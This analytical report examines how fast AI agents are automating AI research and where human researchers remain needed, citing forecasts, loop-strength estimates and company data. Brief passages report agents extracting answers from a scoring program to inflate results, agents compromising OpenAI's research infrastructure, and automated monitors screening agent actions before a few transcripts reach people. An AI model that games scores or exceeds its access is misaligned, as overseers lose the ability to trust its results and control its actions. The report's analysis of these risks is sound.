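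Reports by Anthropic's engineers imply a gain of nine per cent per index point (fourfold over 16 points), which puts the loop's strength at about 0.56. A one per cent gain in efficiency then leads to a further 0.56 per cent, then 0.32 per cent and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. A loop this weak can't sustain an acceleration, but if compute and staff keep growing at a steady rate, capability ends up growing about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback.

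By the same arithmetic, a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. METR's finding that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 is therefore compatible with a loop strength well below one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Progress can be fast without amplifying itself, and self-amplifying progress can look ordinary at first. The slope of a benchmark score is not enough to tell the two apart, which would require measuring the links of the loop over several generations of models.

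### Checking the nine per cent

The nine per cent is probably too high as an average for the period it covers. It rests on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only two to four per cent a point. The fourfold figure also comes from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are the gap between two other models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

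A larger problem is that research also needs compute, so faster engineers do not produce proportionally more of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also contributes a third of research output, a fourfold gain in labour raises output by only about 60 per cent. That is a gain of less than three per cent per point, which lowers the loop's strength to 0.19.

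On the other hand, the figure is an average over a period starting in February 2025, and the later part of that period probably matters more. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025. The October polls at Anthropic, in which the average reported gain was 12-fold, came out after the calibration.

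OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This suggests that agents have become much more useful, but also that research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If so, the return to research has fallen unless efficiency growth has sped up too. If effort grew sixfold a year and efficiency still only tripled, each index point would have to add 25 per cent to research effort instead of 15.

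So the 15 per cent figure is no more certain than the nine. The table shows how it changes with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, assuming in every case that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, small scale) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, scale of the leading models) | 18% |
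| 3-fold (Ho and colleagues, the value in the calibration) | 15% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess, including training after pretraining) | 7% |

If Ho's best guess is right, nine per cent is already enough. In a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Growth spurts

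Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result is cheap, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where it is expensive, such as designing architectures. They represent this by splitting training into two necessary processes whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and AI improves only A₂. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 2, so that each process uses half a unit of compute and A is 1. A hundredfold gain in A₂ reduces the second process's compute to 0.005 units and the total to 0.505, which raises A to 1.98. Further gains in A₂ can't raise A above 2, because the first process still uses half a unit. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took.

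The loop weakens as A₂ improves. At the start, a one per cent gain in A₂ raises A by half a per cent, but after the hundredfold gain, it raises A by only a hundredth of a per cent. An observer could therefore correctly measure the loop's strength as above one even if the growth spurt is temporary.

The second process may also have limited room for improvement, like the half-efficient kernel mentioned earlier. Google's figures imply that the kernel AlphaEvolve sped up took about five per cent of Gemini's training time. If it had been running at 50 per cent efficiency, a perfect version would have saved less than three per cent of total training time.

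If A₁ stands for the conceptual part of research, the formula models this report's question. Agents could improve filters, settings and kernels a hundredfold without even doubling overall efficiency, because nobody had found a better architecture. But the formula fits only loosely, because the transformer was not a separate process with its own compute use, and refinements may multiply with a new architecture instead of adding to it. If A were A₁ × A₂, a hundredfold gain in A₂ would raise A a hundredfold. Results from retraining experiments fall between these two cases, because the separate gains partly overlapped.

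In Burtsev's model, the limit on progress applies to a whole paradigm. The strength of the loop is the feedback from AI to research divided by the "hardness" of further progress, which rises as capability x approaches the paradigm's limit. With the limit set at 1, Burtsev's reference case has a hardness of 2/(1 − x). If the feedback stays at 5, a value chosen for illustration, the loop's strength is 2.5 at x = 0 and 1.25 at x = 0.5. It falls to 1 at x = 0.6, and after that each round of progress is smaller than the last. If a new paradigm found at that point doubles the limit, the strength rises to 3.5 and progress accelerates again.

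A field's acceleration can become self-sustaining without a new paradigm but later need one to continue. Whether AI will be able to find one by then depends on how far the current paradigm is from its limit, which nobody knows.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast research can accelerate. Burtsev shows that even with extra researchers, a gain can't multiply by more than the loop's strength in each cycle. With a strength of 2.5 and six months between models, a lead could grow at most 2.5-fold every six months. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* likewise predicts that an explosive phase will end once the cycle can't get any shorter.

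### Research tasks that stay with people

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research a unit of compute produces on those tasks. With fixed staff and compute, research accelerates only if both improve fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do, research is eventually limited by how fast people do the others. If it only learns new tasks, the company has to spread the same compute over more of them.

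If AI did half of all research tasks at no cost, the maximum speedup in Tadepalli's model would depend on how easily more output from one task can make up for less from another. If it can't at all, research can go at most twice as fast. With his central value for this substitution, it can go up to six times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent of tasks, research could go at most 10 or about 370 times as fast, respectively. So a small remainder of conceptual work could severely limit the speedup or hardly matter, depending on a number he borrowed from models of the wider economy.

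Tadepalli estimates the share of tasks AI can do by assuming that it can do every task shorter than its time horizon. Combining this assumption with the time skilled people took on METR's test tasks, he finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. His central estimates are 3.45 for the return on capability and 1.07 for the return on efficiency, and each needs to exceed one. Both exceeded one in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns that this is not a probability. The return on efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. The growth rate of efficiency accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

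The high return on capability depends on treating a task's difficulty as its length, so that a growing horizon eventually covers every task. Conceptual shifts may not fit this assumption, since one person might think of one in an afternoon or a thousand people might miss it for a decade. If AI could never do some fixed share of tasks however long its horizon grew, the capability condition would eventually fail. Tadepalli also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so his result only concerns whether AI labour can replace human labour.

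### Narrow gains and broad ones

AI research could accelerate without most other AI capabilities improving faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research requires only the narrow capabilities.

Improvement in algorithmic efficiency can speed up while growth in broad capability slows. In an invented example, successive doublings of efficiency take 12, 9.6 and 7.7 months. The first doubling adds 10 points of broad capability, the second 7 and the third 4.9, because the easily learned abilities come first and data for the others are scarce. Broad capability therefore grows by 10 points a year during the first doubling but by less than 8 during the third.

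Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely to be narrow in the near term. They imagine AI solving long-standing mathematical puzzles while messier fields progress slowly. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly disputes the common inference that general superintelligence would arrive soon after AI automates its own research, arguing that broad abilities may require interaction with the real world.

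A narrow automated research loop might still find new paradigms if this mostly takes running many experiments and comparing their scores, but it would miss them if the search takes broad judgement that the loop lacks. Current benchmarks favour easily checked tasks, so they would not show which is the case.

### Can more labour make up for limited compute?

The calibration assumes that better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally. The extreme case described earlier, in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, shows how the loop can stop if they don't. In that case, a company with T = 100 and A = 50 has a capability of 5,000. If agents then improve its algorithms tenfold, its capability rises only to 10,000, whereas it would rise to 50,000 if capability were simply A × T. Further efficiency gains then add no capability, no matter how much each new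 model helps researchers. Real algorithms probably depend less on scale than this, but the largest gains on record did depend on it.

Experiments need compute as well as labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether labour can replace compute by studying what companies bought. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Researchers became much more expensive relative to compute over that period, so if the two can replace each other, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute.

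The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which means that when pay doubles relative to the price of compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. At that elasticity, plentiful AI labour could largely make up for fixed compute, for instance by designing experiments more carefully.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its newest models. Models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments. An explosion on fixed compute would then require ideas to become easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because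 human researchers alone could then set one off.

The data are too poor to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments stays constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight depend on each other.

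How much compute limits AI research may depend on the kind of research. Agents can test a data filter or an activation function on small models, so careful work can save a lot of compute. An idea whose advantage appears only at scale needs a large experiment, however clever its inventor. If some new paradigms are like this, compute would limit the search for them more than it limits incremental improvements.

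Compute need not stay fixed, because a company with a better model earns more and can buy more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic loop to be slower than the research loop inside the laboratory, but it could lift the total feedback above one even if the research loop stayed below one. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, doubts that either loop would produce a clean exponential. He expects friction and repeated work to grow as companies add agents and compute, making progress closer to a straight line.

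### Three answers and their forecasts

The formula for growth spurts roughly shows what each answer to the paradigm question predicts. Suppose the conceptual part, A₁, and everything else, A₂, both improve 1.5-fold a year while people do the research, and agents then raise the growth of A₂ to tenfold a year. If incremental improvements are enough, A₁ doesn't matter and overall efficiency grows at the same rate as A₂. If new paradigms are needed and agents learn to find them after two years, A₁ also grows tenfold a year from the third year. If only people can find them, A₁ keeps growing 1.5-fold a year.

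Dated forecasts fit these answers only loosely. Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system will train its own successor by the end of 2028, but only a 30 per cent chance that one will by the end of 2027. He did not go higher for 2027 because he thinks AI research needs some creative and unorthodox insights, which AI had not yet supplied in a major way. The extra 30 points for 2028 therefore partly reflect the chance that AI will supply such insights by then, and partly the additional time for engineering. In the remaining 40 per cent of cases, he expects people will have to invent the next step.

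The AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 mostly fits the view that incremental improvements are enough, because Kokotajlo does not think automation has to wait for the missing paradigm shifts. thezvi gives this milestone a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, but would be surprised if nothing close to it appeared by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, now expects very rapid progress soon and thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to 12 months.

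Other forecasts are mainly about speed, not paradigms. In METR's pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave eight per cent. Fourteen months later there was a 1.9-fold acceleration at one company, which suggests these odds were too low, though it was on a different measure.

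Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 is much higher, but the version above that gives labour a third of the credit is 0.19, within Naam's range. Much of the apparent disagreement could come from whether one counts faster engineers or faster research. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam also argued that there was no sign yet of faster AI progress, an argument that METR's report on Anthropic has since weakened. The Noahpinion article also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.

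| Answer | Yearly growth in efficiency, years 1 to 4 of the example | Path | Closest dated forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increments suffice | 10, 10, 10, 10 | A lasting jump in speed | AI Futures Project, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027; Clark, May 2026: 30% by the end of 2027 |
| Shifts are needed and AI finds them | 2.6, 1.7, 10, 10 | A spurt, a slowdown, then a larger jump | Clark: a further 30% by the end of 2028 |
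| Shifts are needed and only people find them | 2.6, 1.7, 1.5, 1.5 | A spurt, then the old pace | Clark: the remaining 40% |
| Could fit more than one answer | – | – | METR pilot, August 2025: 8–20% for a threefold speed-up by 2029; Naam, September 2026: loop five to ten times too weak |

The example keeps every growth rate fixed, so it leaves out the feedback loop. If the loop's strength were above one, the jumps in the first two rows would keep getting larger. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the feedback and finds that AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it is now, and might be ten times as fast. It rules out 30 times as fast "absent a major paradigm shift".

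The second and third answers make the same predictions for the first two years. METR measured Anthropic's acceleration only about a year after it began, so even a perfect measurement could not have shown whether agents will find the next shift or people will have to find it.

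## Where human researchers are still needed

At Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026, AI agents do much of the coding, debugging and running of experiments, while people choose the goals and decide what to do with the results. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from the companies themselves, and *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, warns that such evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. METR's review of Anthropic is a partial exception, though Lorica reports that METR interviewed only about 15 employees. Staff surveys are weaker evidence still. An earlier METR review (2026) of Anthropic's February risk report found that its staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating the effects it asked about.

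### Who does each step of the loop

Writing code is the most automated step. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May. This figure covers lines added to the production codebase that the company can attribute to Claude, so it excludes scripts and experimental code. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Apexa Rai reports from the company's stock-market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the codebase in September.

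According to the filing, engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Favaro and Clark had reported an eightfold increase for the typical engineer in the previous quarter. They warned that even this figure almost certainly overstated the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Part of the jump from eight to 45 may arise because the first figure describes a typical engineer and the second an average. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone more than double an individual researcher's productivity.

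Agents also run and repair experiments. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else, and Claude found the debugging flag responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two or three days. Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended tasks in May, up from 26 per cent six months earlier. Another Claude model judged the sessions, counting a success only if the agent had clearly finished without needing correction.

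OpenAI's agents seem to need more help, although the two companies measured different tasks in different ways. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome.

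People still do most of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's six phases of research: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output of every kind grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total. This share may understate the agents' part in planning, because OpenAI counted tokens and an important decision can take a single sentence. OpenAI also says its staff choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

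In September Anthropic combined all kinds of research work in one measure, its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than one per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where an AI would have to identify a problem, develop and test a solution and deploy it by itself.

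These are shares of work, and the work Claude led may have produced much more or much less than 26 per cent of the progress. Infobae reports that staff similarly told METR in October that research at Anthropic advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more.

Researchers now spend more of their time managing agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes Anthropic's study of its own staff. Setting up, directing and supervising agents made up 22 per cent of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10 per cent the previous autumn. Agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person. According to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on the same study, reading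 all the agents' output could take some teams more than half of the working week.

### What the 64 per cent test measured

Favaro and Clark also describe a test of research judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments from working sessions between January and March 2026. In each, a researcher was using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic showed several Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64 per cent of the time, the figure given earlier.

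Anthropic had picked these moments because the person's choice left room for improvement, so the result does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Favaro and Clark say this is not a like-for-like comparison. In a footnote, they report that on 127 other moments, when the person had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, the model would match people overall only if more than two-thirds of research decisions were like the detours.

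The judge also knew the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to guess the outcome of the model's. The sample is small, so chance alone could move the 64 per cent by about eight points either way. The test is better for comparing models with each other, and the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is some evidence that their judgement is improving.

All of these decisions were about the next step in an investigation that somebody had already chosen, and the researcher could usually see within the session whether the step had helped. Favaro and Clark are probably right that day-to-day research is largely a chain of such decisions, but the test did not cover whether the investigation was worth starting.

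### Judgements that resist automation

Choosing a research problem is still hard to automate when no score exists to guide the choice. In the weak-to-strong study, agents designed every experiment, but people had picked the problem and built the scoring program. An agent choosing between research on data efficiency and research on longer context would have no such score, and it might take years to learn which choice was better.

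It is hard to back an idea that looks weak at small scale, because the small-scale results are misleading. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning failed on its first small models, and the agents that wrote papers abandoned ideas after similarly poor results. Somebody has to decide whether the idea is wrong or the model is too small, and the only way to find out is to run a larger, more expensive experiment.

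Deciding whether to start a very large training run is difficult partly because such runs are too rare for people or AI systems to learn much from them. The decision also involves many smaller choices about data, architecture and settings, which nobody can test together at full size beforehand.

Recognising when a benchmark no longer measures what matters is also hard. A higher score looks like success to an agent trying to raise it. Favaro and Clark note that models often level off below 100 per cent because some of a benchmark's questions are ambiguous or unsolvable. Gains beyond that point may only mean that a model has learned the benchmark's mistakes. Similarly, the weak-to-strong agents that extracted answers from the scoring program raised their scores without making real progress.

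Slow or expensive feedback explains much of the difficulty in these cases, even though they look like failures of creativity. The remedies for slow or expensive feedback are more compute, better ways to predict large runs from small ones, and records of past decisions that a model can learn from. Anthropic's 129 detours are a small example of such a record, and a large company could collect many thousands. If the problem is instead a lack of originality, faster feedback will only show an agent sooner that its conventional ideas are mediocre. Fixing that would require a different kind of search, such as starting many agents in deliberately different directions, or possibly a new training method.

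An experiment could help to show whether a model lacks originality or judgement. Researchers could train it only on text from before an important discovery, ask it for research ideas, and then ask it to rank a list of ideas that included the one that eventually succeeded. If the model never proposed that idea but ranked it highly, it would lack originality. If it proposed the idea but ranked it low, it would lack judgement, which better feedback might improve. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were closer to the second case, since their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers but the agents dropped them too soon.

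### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which came up earlier as a limit on growth spurts, has a simple formula for the speed-up of a whole job:

speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the work that people keep, measured by how long it took before automation, and s is how many times faster AI does the rest. Suppose a project used to take 100 days. People keep 10 days of the work, and AI does the other 90 days' worth 20 times faster, in 4.5 days. The project now takes 14.5 days, so it is about 6.9 times as fast. Even if the AI worked instantly, the project would take 10 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10. If people keep only one day of the work and AI is still 20 times faster at the rest, the project takes 5.95 days and is about 16.8 times as fast.

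| Share of work that people keep | AI 5 times faster | AI 20 times faster | AI 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 5% | 4.2 | 10.3 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50.3 | 100 |

If people still do 10 per cent of the research work and AI does the rest 20 times faster than they would, halving the human share speeds up research more than making the AI another ten times faster. The faster AI would raise the overall speed-up to only 9.6 times.

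Something similar may explain why Anthropic's code output has grown so much faster than its models have improved. Code per engineer rose more than 45-fold, while METR found that the models were improving about twice as fast as before. By the formula, a 45-fold speedup in coding would roughly double the overall pace if coding used to be about half of the work and nothing else sped up. This is only an illustration, because lines of code overstate output and progress also depends on compute. But Favaro and Clark report that human review of code has become a bottleneck at Anthropic and staff using AI now produce far more ideas than the company can pursue.

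### What the formula leaves out

The human share can change because a company can reorganise the work. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to the codebase before it merges. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People could therefore read fewer changes, although the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds of those bugs. People can also work while the agents do. If the 4.5 days of AI work in the example overlapped completely with the 10 human days, the project would take 10 days instead of 14.5. But the human share can also grow, since more results need more people to judge them, as the rise in supervision at Anthropic suggests.

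Running many cheap experiments can sometimes replace good judgement. Suppose one in five of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. If each test costs $200, finding a working idea costs about $1,000 with the researcher's judgement and $10,000 with the agent's, which a company could easily afford. If each test costs $1 million, the figures are $5 million and $50 million. The agent would also produce more false successes. If one bad idea in 20 passes by luck, the agent would find two or three false successes for each real one and would have to retest every idea that passed. So plentiful compute can replace judgement in choosing a data filter, but much less so for ideas that work only at large scale.

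Experiments also take time that neither people nor AI can shorten by working faster. If fixed-length training runs took five of the original 100 days and people still did 10 days of the work, the speed-up would fall from 6.9 to 5.2.

Like Edison's percentages, the formula also counts only hours, so it ignores how much work a bad choice of direction would waste.

### How long the human part will last

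Favaro and Clark suspect that research taste is another ability that AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. The rise in Claude-led work from less than one per cent to 26 per cent within six months fits this view, and thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. An unnamed contact at Anthropic told Dwarkesh Patel that AI would surpass human researchers within nine months, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026), the contact gave no details of the model, evaluation or evidence. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

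The opposite view is that more compute and data may not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Favaro and Clark include this among their possible futures and say that progress might then require a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. They think this outcome is unlikely because every ability they can measure has kept improving. But nobody has measured the hardest judgements, and steady progress on tasks with quick feedback is weak evidence about decisions whose results take a year to appear.

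The role of human researchers will probably shrink unevenly. Companies have thousands of recorded sessions from which models could learn to choose the next step in an investigation, but very few examples of choosing a research programme or approving a very large run. Even then, people might be needed for only a few decisions a year, though those decisions could still determine how far the rest of the research gets.

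### Needed for progress or wanted for oversight

Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. They add that companies might go on employing people even then, for instance because of regulation. OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities is therefore ambiguous. The company may think its agents would choose badly, or it may want people to stay in control however well the agents choose. It could tell these explanations apart by letting agents set the priorities for a few small projects and comparing the results.

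People already review only a tiny fraction of what agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Automated monitors checked every action and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 reached a person. Human oversight therefore depends heavily on automated systems selecting the right 50. Chan and colleagues want companies to measure whether oversight can keep pace as research accelerates.

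Human oversight takes time, and by Amdahl's law it reduces the speed-up by a larger share as AI gets faster. In a project where people do one per cent of the work, adding another one per cent for safety checks cuts the speed-up from 16.8 to 14.5 if AI is 20 times faster than people. If AI is 100 times faster, the speed-up falls from about 50 to 34. A company in a close race would then have a strong reason to drop the checks.

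But weak oversight can also delay research. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training jobs and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On 7 August it placed further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model, because it might have critical cyber capabilities. People at OpenAI could still hold back a particular model, and the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59 per cent in the following week. But increased training of other models offset about 85 per cent of that decline.
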